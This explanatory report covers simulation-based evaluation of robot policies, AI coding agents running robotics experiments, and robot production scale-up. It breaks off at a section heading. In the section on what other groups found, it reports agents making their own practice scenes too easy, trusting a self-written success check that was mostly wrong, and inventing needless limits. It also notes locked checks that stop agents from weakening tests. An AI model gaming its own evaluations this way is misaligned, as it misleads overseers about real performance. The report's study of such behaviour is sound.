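In sim-to-real transfer, a policy learns in simulation, but the policies that engineers evaluate in a simulator have usually learned from real demonstrations. Engineers test them in simulation to save robot time, as Sato and colleagues did in reconstructed scenes and Wang and colleagues did in world models. These policies may score lower in simulation than on the robot because the simulated images and contacts are unfamiliar.

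A gap between simulated and real success rates does little harm if it is about the same for every policy. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argue that a simulator has to rank policies correctly but doesn't have to reproduce their real success rates, because engineers use it to decide which version to keep.

### Measuring how well a simulator predicts

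The most common measure is the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's r calculated across policies:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the success rate of policy i in simulation, yᵢ is its success rate on the robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. The correlation r is 1 if the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie on a rising straight line and 0 if simulated and real scores have no linear relationship. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that when r is low, engineers have to check most changes on hardware, which defeats the purpose of simulation even if the policies work well on the robot.

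Li and colleagues proposed a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which looks only at the order. Two policies violate the ranking if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and the size of the violation is the difference between their real success rates. For each policy, MMRV takes the largest violation that involves it, then averages these over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

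where vᵢⱼ = |yᵢ − yⱼ| if policies i and j are in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Confusing two policies that are almost equally good costs little, while confusing a good one with a bad one costs a lot.

Suppose engineers compare three policies:

| Policy | Success on the robot | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 55% |
| C | 30% | 10% |

The correlation r is high, at about 0.87, but the simulator ranks B above A when A's real success rate is 0.2 higher. The largest violation is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, so MMRV is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. An engineer who trusted the simulator would choose B, which fails twice as often as A on the robot. The simulated success rates are also off by 30, 5 and 20 points, an average of about 18. Neither r nor MMRV measures this error. If a simulator exactly halved every success rate, r would be 1 and MMRV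 would be 0.

Replay error is the average squared difference between the real and simulated motions under the same commands. Engineers also minimize it in system identification, and measuring it requires no new robot trials. A large error is strong evidence of a large reality gap, but a small error is weaker evidence that the simulator will rank policies correctly, because a replay doesn't run the policy. The policy might react differently to simulated images than to real ones, and its reactions can enlarge small errors.

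Replays that involve contact are also sensitive to where the objects start. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) replayed 3,525 human demonstrations in a simulator and got 3,445 to succeed. When a replay failed, the software shifted the object slightly and tried again, because a small error in the object's position can change the moment of contact.

### What makes a simulator predictive

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, an early set of simulated environments for testing policies trained on real data. They fitted the simulated arm's control settings to recorded motion, pasted photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects, and copied real colors and textures onto the objects and the robot. They then compared how six checkpoints performed in simulation and on a Google robot on three kinds of task (picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers).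 The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.924, and the MMRV averaged 0.056.

The usual shortcut in machine learning is to measure how closely a network's outputs match demonstrations it wasn't trained on. For the same six checkpoints, this gave a correlation of only 0.308. Varying the simulator's appearance at random, instead of matching it to the real room, gave 0.778.

Partial corrections to the images did not reliably help. In a test with three policies and a set of drawers, MMRV was 0.087 with no corrections and 0.050 with all of them. When the team corrected the background and the drawers but not the robot, it rose to 0.142. Li and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between parts of the image interfered with the policies.

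A policy called Octo-Base did much worse in simulation when the arm's surface looked different, while another, RT-1-X, was less affected. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same pattern.

SIMPLER covered mostly rigid objects. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, extended the idea to a plush toy and a rope. They modeled each object as a dense network of masses and springs, fitted the springs' stiffness to a video of a person handling the object, and rendered the images with Gaussian splatting. They tested four types of policy, with several checkpoints of each, on packing the toy into a box, threading the rope through a clip and pushing a rigid T-shaped block.

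| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope threading | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without matching colors to the robot's cameras | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without the fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab, a standard simulator | not possible | 0.237 | 0.649 |

The figures are correlations. Color mattered most for pushing the block and the fitted physics mattered most for packing the toy, so engineers can't assume the same part of the simulator will matter most for every task. Even the full version misranked some checkpoints. Its MMRV for the rope was 0.174, which means that a checkpoint's worst misordering involved, on average, a real difference of about 17 points.

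*Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) describes EgoGym, a simulator that gives up realistic images for variety and speed. It generates scenes automatically, with random textures and 915 different objects to pick up. The team sent four checkpoints of a picking policy to an evaluator who did not know the simulated results, and compared 250 real attempts with 5,000 simulated ones. They report close agreement, but give no correlation figure and acknowledge that the real data is limited.

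Absolute success rates were close too. The finished policy picked up objects in 83% of attempts on its main robot and 80% in EgoGym. For π0.5, the figures were 25% and 21%. Crude images may have been enough because the picking policy had learned from 289 real environments and received the position of the point to grasp.

EgoGym also helped the team improve the policy. In simulation, one checkpoint often grasped an object without lifting it far enough. The researchers traced this to frames in the training recordings where the gripper barely moved after closing. They removed those frames and got a better checkpoint.

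Precise tasks are harder to predict. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 across eight tasks for a single policy. This measures how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for that policy, not which of several policies is best. The 0.84 is also based on a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks. With plain success rates, the correlation was 0.96 on five simpler tasks, such as sorting blocks by color, and 0.74 when the company included three tasks that required precision.

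On one of the precise tasks, placing a pair of glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. Videos suggest it failed in simulation because it needed more attempts there. The real robot picked up a spoon on its first try, while the simulated one needed about ten. Retrying works with a spoon, but a badly placed pair of glasses can fold up, and the policy had not learned to deal with folded glasses.

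A simulator can also count successes wrongly. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated part that counts as inserted because it has reached the right depth, though it would not hold in a real fixture. Better physics won't correct this, so engineers have to check the success rule against real outcomes.

### Adapting the policy to the simulator

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators, using five vision-language-action models and nine tabletop tasks. The tests varied the images, the objects and their layout, and the wording of the instruction. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.785 for REALM, 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.402 for SIMPLER.

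SIMPLER's correlation is far below the 0.924 that Li and colleagues had measured, but the robot, tasks and policies were all different. A correlation therefore applies only to the simulator, robot, tasks and policies it was measured with, and engineers who change any of these have to measure it again.

The recipe is to train each policy briefly on demonstrations from the simulator before testing it there, so that unfamiliar images distort its score less. In *REALM*, this raised the average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 and cut MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator was worse at showing which changes to a scene hurt the policies most than it was with no extra training, probably because the policies had begun to memorize the simulated tasks.

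After extra training, the network in the simulator is no longer the one that runs on the robot, a drawback Wang, Ruan and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. The simulated score then depends on both how good the policy was to begin with and how well it adapts to the simulator.

### How much evidence the correlations rest on

Most of these correlations come from a handful of policies:

| Study | What it compared | Correlation |
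|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6 checkpoints, 3 kinds of task | 0.924 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several checkpoints of 4 policy types, 3 tasks | 0.901 to 0.944 |
| Cui and colleagues | 4 checkpoints of 1 policy, 1 kind of task | No figure given |
| X Square Robot | 1 policy, 8 tasks | 0.84 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 policies, 9 tasks | 0.785, or 0.878 after extra training |

A single correlation of 0.924 across six policies has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.99. For a correlation of 0.785 across five policies, the interval is about −0.3 to 0.99, which includes zero. Averaging over several tasks or conditions narrows these intervals only somewhat, because each task or condition tests the same few policies.

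The real success rates are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues ran each checkpoint 16 to 27 times per task. The *Recipe* study ran five real trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change, or about 45 per policy for each type of change. With 45 trials, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time, which is enough to swap two similar policies in the real ranking.

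Correlations are also high when a study mixes very good policies with very bad ones. Wang, Ruan and colleagues tested six policies on seven tasks. Three succeeded in 54% to 66% of real trials and the other three in 2% to 7%. The correlation between their real and simulated averages is 0.998, but almost all of it comes from the gap between the two groups. It would still have been 0.98 if the simulator had reversed the order of the policies within each group.

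Telling the groups apart is still useful because engineers can drop the bad policies without running them on the robot. Choosing between the best two is much harder. Their averages on the real robot were 65.7% and 63.6%, and reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 8,000 robot trials per policy. Engineers rarely need to know which is better, since the two would do almost equally well.

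Engineers who test hundreds of versions of a policy in one simulator and keep the highest-scoring one also risk favoring versions that benefit from the simulator's errors, as training does. New robot trials of the chosen version would show whether this had happened.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

Sometimes engineers need to know how often a policy will succeed, not just whether it beats another. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated trials with a few real ones to get a confidence interval for the real average. Their method, SureSim, uses paired trials, in which the robot and the simulator attempt the same task with the same object from the same starting position. In its simplest form, the estimate is

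real average ≈ (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average score in N additional simulated trials. The second term is a correction, equal to the average difference between the real score y and the simulated score f in n paired trials. If the simulator overestimates the score by 10 points on average, the correction subtracts 10 points. A poor simulator makes the interval wider, but the interval remains valid because the correction uses real scores from the robot.

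Simulated trials are cheap, so N can be very large, and the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the correction. Its variance is the variance of the differences y − f, divided by n. With robot trials alone, the variance would be that of y, divided by n. The simulator therefore helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. If y and f have equal variances and their correlation across paired trials is r, then

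variance of (y − f) = 2(1 − r) × variance of y

At r = 0.5, the two variances are equal, so the simulator doesn't reduce the number of robot trials needed. At r = 0.7, the variance falls by 40%, so the robot needs up to 40% fewer trials.

This r compares individual trials of one policy, so it can be low even when the correlation across policies is high. Suppose several policies each have the same success rate in simulation as in reality, but fail on different objects in simulation than they do in reality. The simulator would rank the policies perfectly but couldn't predict any single trial. Single trials are also hard to predict because a real robot can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same position. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real one.

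They tested two policies on picking up and placing about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time and scores that gave partial credit:

| Policy | Correlation across paired trials | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Robot trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Just over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Just over 20% |
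| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

From the variances alone, we would expect savings of 48% and 35% in the first two tests. The actual savings were smaller, probably because the method's intervals are guaranteed to be valid even for small samples, which makes them conservative.

The guarantee also requires the additional simulated trials to represent the same range of situations as the real ones. In the second test, π0 averaged 0.825 on the robot and 0.820 in the paired simulations, so the correction was 0.005. But it averaged 0.772 in the additional simulations, which gives an estimate of 0.777, or 0.048 below the average on the robot. The additional objects came from a library of 3D models and were evidently harder to handle than the real ones. Whether 0.777 or 0.825 is more accurate depends on which set of objects better resembles those the robot will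 handle in use.

In the third test, the robot's average score was 0.983, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict. The scores of a policy reliable enough for a production line would vary even less. Simulated trials can replace robot trials of such a policy only if the simulator reproduces the rare cases where the real robot fails.

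## How much robotics research can AI agents do by themselves?

Much of the work behind sim-to-real transfer happens at a computer. Engineers write reward functions, choose randomization ranges, read the logs of failed runs and change the training code. Language models have taken on more of this work since 2023, and in 2026 they began running experiments on physical robots. The time this saves depends on how much of a project is computer work and whether AI can also manage the physical trials.

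### From writing rewards to running experiments

Rewards are hard to write because training reinforces any behavior that scores well, including behavior nobody wanted. *Eureka* (2023) used GPT-4 to write candidate reward programs. A policy trained on them in simulation, and GPT-4 used statistics from the training to write better ones. With these rewards, a simulated robot hand learned to spin a pen. It first practiced turning the pen to random orientations, then the spin itself. Policies that skipped either stage could not complete a single spin.

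In *DrEureka* (2024), a language model also chose the ranges for domain randomization. A four-legged robot trained this way walked 34% faster and 20% farther on various real surfaces than one trained with rewards and ranges designed by people. In another test, the robot balanced on a yoga ball for minutes at a time.

Researchers next used coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files, running programs and reading the results, so they can test their own work and try again. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) dates the arrival of general-purpose coding agents in robotics to 2026. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), one agent ran a project to train a simulated four-legged robot on four GPUs. The agent had to choose training settings and deal with problems such as simulator startup failures.

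Programs written by a language model can also transfer from simulation to reality. *CaP-X* (2026) trained a small language model in simulation to write programs for a robot arm. On a real arm, its programs lifted a cube in 84% of attempts and stacked cubes in 76%. The programs called the same ready-made vision and movement tools in simulation and reality, so the model did not have to learn motor commands from raw images.

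### ENPIRE

In DrEureka, the language model finished revising its designs before the robot moved. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, let coding agents learn from failures on real robots. Their system has four modules:

- **Environment** puts the scene back to a starting state after each attempt and checks whether the attempt succeeded.
- **Policy Improvement** trains or rewrites the policy.
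- **Rollout** runs the policy on one or more robots and records the results.
- **Evolution** has the agents read the logs and published research, decide what to try next, and change the training code.

People did their work before the experiments began, recording a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specifying how accurate and fast the success check had to be. The agents then wrote programs to check and reset each task, and revised them after people assessed them. For a zip tie, the check used two camera views to decide whether the strap had passed through the head. The robots also had fixed safety limits, and breaking one counted as a failure. Once the programs were finished, the agents could use them but not change them, so they could not raise their scores by weakening the test.

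The team built eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, several cameras, a computer with one gaming GPU, and its own coding agent. The grippers could apply only a limited force, so a bad attempt would stall instead of breaking something. Each agent tested its own ideas without anyone approving its individual commands. The agents shared code and results through Git, a tool that programmers use to track and merge changes, so they could copy whatever had worked at another station.

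The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into a target position (Push-T), inserting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, and cutting a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, but they count a run as successful if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44% of single tries would reach 99%, since 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99. In practice the tries are not independent, because the policy can detect and correct its mistakes. That ability is useful in a factory too, though retries take time. The 99% is therefore not comparable with the single-try rates in *Refinery* and *SPARR*.

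In the pin task, the reset program also picked up a pin and held it over the hole, so the policy only had to learn the insertion. The agents aimed for 50 successes in a row, which is still compatible with a true success rate of 93%.

NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page shows how a team of agents improved the pin policy by trying more than 80 ideas over a few hours. One of the most useful was to penalize the policy for departing from demonstrated behavior, which raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Changing the number of examples per training step added 0.9 points. The page also shows a gain of 12.5 points for a step labeled "Re-evaluate". If that means the agents only tested an existing policy again, chance changed the measured success rate as much as the best idea did.

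### Success in simulation did not guarantee success on the robot

Xiao and colleagues tested three coding agents on Push-T: OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (running Kimi K2.6). For this test, the agents wrote control programs instead of training neural networks. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the physical robot. In simulation, Codex and Claude Code reached a 95% success rate in about two hours, and Kimi Code took about twice as long.

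The researchers blame variation in friction, robot dynamics and object movements between trials and between robots. This variation also makes it hard for an agent to tell whether its last change helped or the last few trials were lucky. In later tasks, the team encouraged the agents to combine hand-written programs with trained networks.

Adding robots made the research faster, but not in proportion. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for Push-T from about five hours to two, and the time for pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight robots were about two and a half times as fast as one, so Push-T took about 16 robot-hours instead of five.

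The robots stood idle while their agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model. With eight stations, each agent also spent more time reading about the others' work, so each robot was used for a smaller share of the time. The use of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, grew roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. The total needed for a successful pin policy, which NVIDIA plots on a scale that runs to 15 million tokens, increased much more than the time fell.

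Some of the experience carried over to new tasks. The agents wrote a summary of what they had learned from inserting pins, and agents given this summary reached a high success rate with the graphics card.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much the company's model Claude helps people who are new to robotics. Eight employees with little robotics experience spent a day in August 2025 programming four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. Only four of them, chosen at random, could use Claude.

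The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed incorrect information it found online, dismissed the easiest way to connect, and eventually needed a hint from the organizers. But the other team was faster at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

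With only two teams, differences in skill or luck could explain much of the result. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the second team more than it would slow people who had never relied on it.

In *Project Fetch*, phase two, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Claude took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with an older Claude model had taken 181 minutes, about 19 times as long, and the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes, about 38 times as long.

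These tasks were mostly computer work, such as reading data from a camera and writing a program to steer the robot. Claude did worse when success depended on physical feedback. It could position the robot behind the ball and knock the ball toward the target, but not accurately enough to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch. The human teams were beginners, so the results don't show that Claude is 19 times faster than a robotics engineer. The experiment also didn't test whether Claude could write the low-level policy that moves the robot's legs.

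### What other groups found

A later study, *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), built its own version of ENPIRE and allowed it only five trials per task on a real two-armed robot. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at putting plates in a container, 1 of 10 at folding a towel and none at scanning barcodes. ENPIRE was designed for hours of trials, so this is not a fair test of its best performance, but it does show how much the method depends on having plenty of robot time. *SimEX* and the original ENPIRE study share an author, so the test was not fully independent.

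SimEX itself succeeded in 26 of the same 30 attempts, because its agents did most of their experiments in simulation. An agent first builds a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph. It then makes up tasks, looks for weaknesses in its tools for vision and movement, and improves them. After this, each real trial has several steps:

1. The robot tries the task once.
2. The agent replays the attempt in simulation and corrects the simulator until it reproduces the relevant behavior.
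3. The agent writes several possible repairs, based on different explanations of what went wrong.
4. It tests the repairs in simulation and chooses one for the next real trial.

The five trials took about ten minutes of robot time per task. The simulated cloth was only roughly accurate, but the agents still solved the towel task because they used the simulation to compare methods and then corrected those methods on the real robot. A person still had to reset the scene between trials.

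*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more time on real robots. Three agents practiced five tasks with two robot arms, including putting a banana in a bowl, turning a cup upright and stacking blocks. They had up to 12 hours per task and also had to learn to reset each scene. The researchers then froze the agents' programs and tested them on scenes arranged by a person, with ten attempts per task and partial credit for incomplete attempts.

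| Model | Practice time on the robots | Practice attempts, including resets and probes | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29 hours | 355 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 hours | 597 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49 hours | 672 | 36% |

The agents averaged one attempt every four to six minutes, while Rayyan and colleagues' simulator produced about 100 bowl fetches a minute. The repeated attempts also wore through the gripper pads.

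Success in practice poorly predicted success in the test. Practice on most tasks ended early if an agent achieved ten successes in a row, which happened six times. Only one of the six resulting programs succeeded in all ten test scenes, and two succeeded in only four each. The agents had reset the practice scenes themselves and made them too easy. In Push-T, for example, only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice scenes required turning the block by more than 90°, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

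The agents also drew general rules from single accidents. Of the 116 test attempts that failed or only partly succeeded, 87 did so because of a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself. For example, Fable 5.1 had decided that the arm could reach only 0.49 m, although tilting the gripper would have extended its reach to 0.56 m.

GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 41% to 88% when it controlled the robot directly, looking at new images and choosing each command, although this test used only five scenes per task. The median time per attempt also rose from 3.8 to 12.8 minutes, which is too slow for most factory work.

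Wang, Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from experience or only benefit from more attempts. In simulation, they compared one long session with the best of three sessions a third as long. On average, the long session was better for all five models, by 3 to 32 percentage points. This was partly because some agents needed longer than a short session to succeed for the first time.

An incorrect success check can make an agent perform worse. In one simulated run, Opus 5 wrote its own check, which later reported success on 699 attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. The agent saved the check as a reliable tool and kept using it. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. ENPIRE's agents were at less risk of this because people had assessed their checks first.

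Physical experiments can also correct mistakes that recorded data does not reveal. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a coding agent developed policies for a motorized endoscope, a flexible camera for looking inside the body, while people authorized the physical trials. Recorded data supported one method of inserting the endoscope, but trials showed that this method was hazardous once the policy reacted to its own movements. After the agent used the failed trials to revise the policy, successful insertions rose from 2 of 21 with the first version to 17 of 21 with the fourth.

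### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight coding agents on 456 difficult simulated tasks. In the most realistic setting, the agents received only sensor readings and usually could not reset the scene. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% of the tasks.

For 391 of the tasks, the researchers also gave agents the simulator's exact state and unlimited resets. With this help, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 77%, compared with 30% in the realistic setting. Resets helped it more than knowing the exact positions of objects. That fits the ENPIRE results, where automatic resets made long series of experiments possible. But in the easier setting, an agent could search for a sequence of movements that worked once and submit it for exact replay, which would be much less reliable on a real robot.

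The simulation normally paused while the agents were thinking. On 54 tasks that the researchers tested both ways, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 with the pause and 17 without it.

*RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of engineering work, including training policies and building vision systems. When agents could practice on the same tasks that the final test used, their practice scores predicted the final scores to within 5 points. When the test added disturbances the agents had not seen, scores fell 19 points below practice on one set of tasks and 41 on another. Some agents had practiced with disturbances they invented, but none closed the gap. Agents also struggled with hardware design, and every robot base they designed scored zero on one test of stability.

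Both benchmarks ran entirely in simulation, so they don't measure how long the agents would need on real robots. Their results suggest that agents are better at improving a score they can measure repeatedly than at preparing for conditions they haven't seen. Preparing for unseen conditions is also the main difficulty in sim-to-real transfer.

### How physical trials limit the speedup

Suppose AI does a share p of a project s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time, so

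speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's formula, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967.

If 60% of a robotics project is computer work and AI does that work 100 times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of its original time, so it goes about 2.5 times faster. If AI does the computer work only 19 times faster, as in the second phase of Project Fetch, the project still goes 2.3 times faster. The project can't go more than 2.5 times faster, however fast the computer work gets, because the physical 40% takes as long as before.

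More robots can shorten the physical part. If eight robots divided it perfectly, it would take 0.05 of the project's original time. The rest takes 0.006, so the whole project would go 1/(0.05 + 0.006), or about 18 times as fast. But ENPIRE's eight robots were only about 2.5 times as fast as one. If the physical part sped up by that much, the project would go about six times as fast. This estimate is rough because ENPIRE's times include the agents' computer work as well as the robot trials.

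Several problems limit the gains from parallel work. The best next experiment often depends on the result of the last one, so agents working in parallel may test ideas that a single agent would have ruled out. They also have to share their results, and two agents may try the same thing. Real robots differ slightly, which makes it harder to tell whether a better score comes from the policy or the machine. More robots also mean more calibration, worn parts and repairs.

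Some work can't be divided among robots. Preparing the first station and agreeing on what counts as success take as long with eight robots as with one. If these tasks make up an eighth of the physical work, or 5% of the original project, the speedup falls from 18 times to about 10, even if the robots divide the rest perfectly. Durability tests can be even harder to shorten. Running eight robots for 125 hours each can't show how one gearbox wears over 1,000 hours, although running all eight for 1,000 hours can show how much gearboxes vary. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) describes automating the trials, checks and resets as a substantial part of building a robot learning system.

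The formula also treats the amount of physical work as fixed, but better simulation can reduce it. Suppose simulation replaces three quarters of the physical work in this example, and AI does that part 100 times faster too. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its original time, making it about nine times faster with a single robot. This is a larger speedup than eight robots would achieve at ENPIRE's rate. SimEX suggests that such savings are possible for some tasks, at least during policy development. Confirming that a finished policy is reliable enough for a factory can still take thousands of real attempts.

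The 60/40 split is only an example. Connecting to a robot's camera is almost all computer work, while developing a durable gearbox involves far more physical testing. The same AI could therefore speed up one project twentyfold and another hardly at all.

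## How fast can robot production grow while people run the factories?

AI can shorten a robot's development, but people still have to build factories, buy parts and assemble the machines. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how long this would take if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and mostly leaves out robots that help to build more robots.

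### Output in 2025

Denain and Rivière estimated the output of five types of robot and how fast it had grown since 2022. The last column is the factor by which output grows each year, which is 2^(12/T) for a doubling time of T months.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
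| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this highly speculative. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing rather than for work.

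They trust the quadruped trend more, because customers use these robots for inspection and security, but their figures are hard to reconcile with company data. They give the Chinese manufacturer Unitree about 40% of the market, or about 32,400 quadrupeds in 2025. Unitree's prospectus lists 33,294 for 2023 through 2025 combined, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That would leave fewer than 900 for 2023 and 2024 together, so either the market total or Unitree's share is probably too high.

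Production of robot arms may be growing faster than the table suggests. China's output of industrial robots rose 26% in the first ten months of 2026, according to figures from the country's statistics bureau reported by the news agency Prime (2026). At that rate, output doubles in three years instead of eight, though the figure covers only one country.

### What a jump in demand could do

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how much faster production can grow when demand surges. For each product, they compared the yearly growth factor before and after the surge. The last column divides the factor after the surge by the factor before it.

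| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

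Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, from the cases they consider most comparable. The range excludes the highest ratio, for an industry that started from almost nothing, and the lowest, for drones. Multiplying the quadrupeds' growth factor of 2.3 by this range gives 3.2 to 5.1, or a doubling time of roughly five to seven months (they give five to eight).

Denain and Rivière apply the same method to humanoids in a scenario where the shock comes at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened to nine months, so output grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. After the shock, the yearly factor rises to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years of such growth would multiply output by about 44 to 170, to between 9 and 34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

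The top of that range requires output to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years, faster than any product in the table grew. Demand for a machine that can replace most manual workers might be stronger than demand for tanks. But governments at war could order car factories to make tanks, and robot makers can't order them to make robots.

### How long the factories take

Output can't rise far above its current trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with an unlimited budget. The usual time in China is ten to twelve months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, but manufacturers can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

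Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space needed to build humanoids on RoboFab, a US plant owned by Agility Robotics with 70,000 square feet of floor and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of the target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to what car factories achieve. At that rate, building ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas.

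Denain and Rivière estimate that building these plants would take 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The estimate for running them looks low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. They acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing implies a higher figure, but expect larger plants to need fewer workers per robot. Even 800,000 workers would not be an obvious obstacle, since most of the jobs need little advanced training and people could learn them while the plants are being built.

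### Why reducers limit the number of humanoids

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little torque, and the reducer trades speed for torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Reducers for robots have to be precise, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them.

For each component, Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output by the number in one robot. The component with the lowest result sets the cap:

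cap = the smallest value of (world output of a component / number per robot)

| Reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for heavily loaded joints such as the hips | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The supply of reducers caps production at about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times 2025 output. This assumes that robot makers get every reducer in the world, including those that now go into other machines, so the practical limit is lower. Supplies of cameras, batteries and bearings are far from limiting production.

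Dexterous hands could lower the cap considerably. Denain and Rivière base their parts list on a fairly simple humanoid without them, and say that hands like those on Tesla's Optimus could triple the number of reducers, adding 44 per robot. If all 44 were strain wave reducers, each robot would need 56 of that type, and the world's supply would be enough for only about 214,000 humanoids. Finger joints also need much smaller gears than those existing suppliers mostly make. But warehouse work and light manufacturing may not require such hands.

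### From 500,000 to several million

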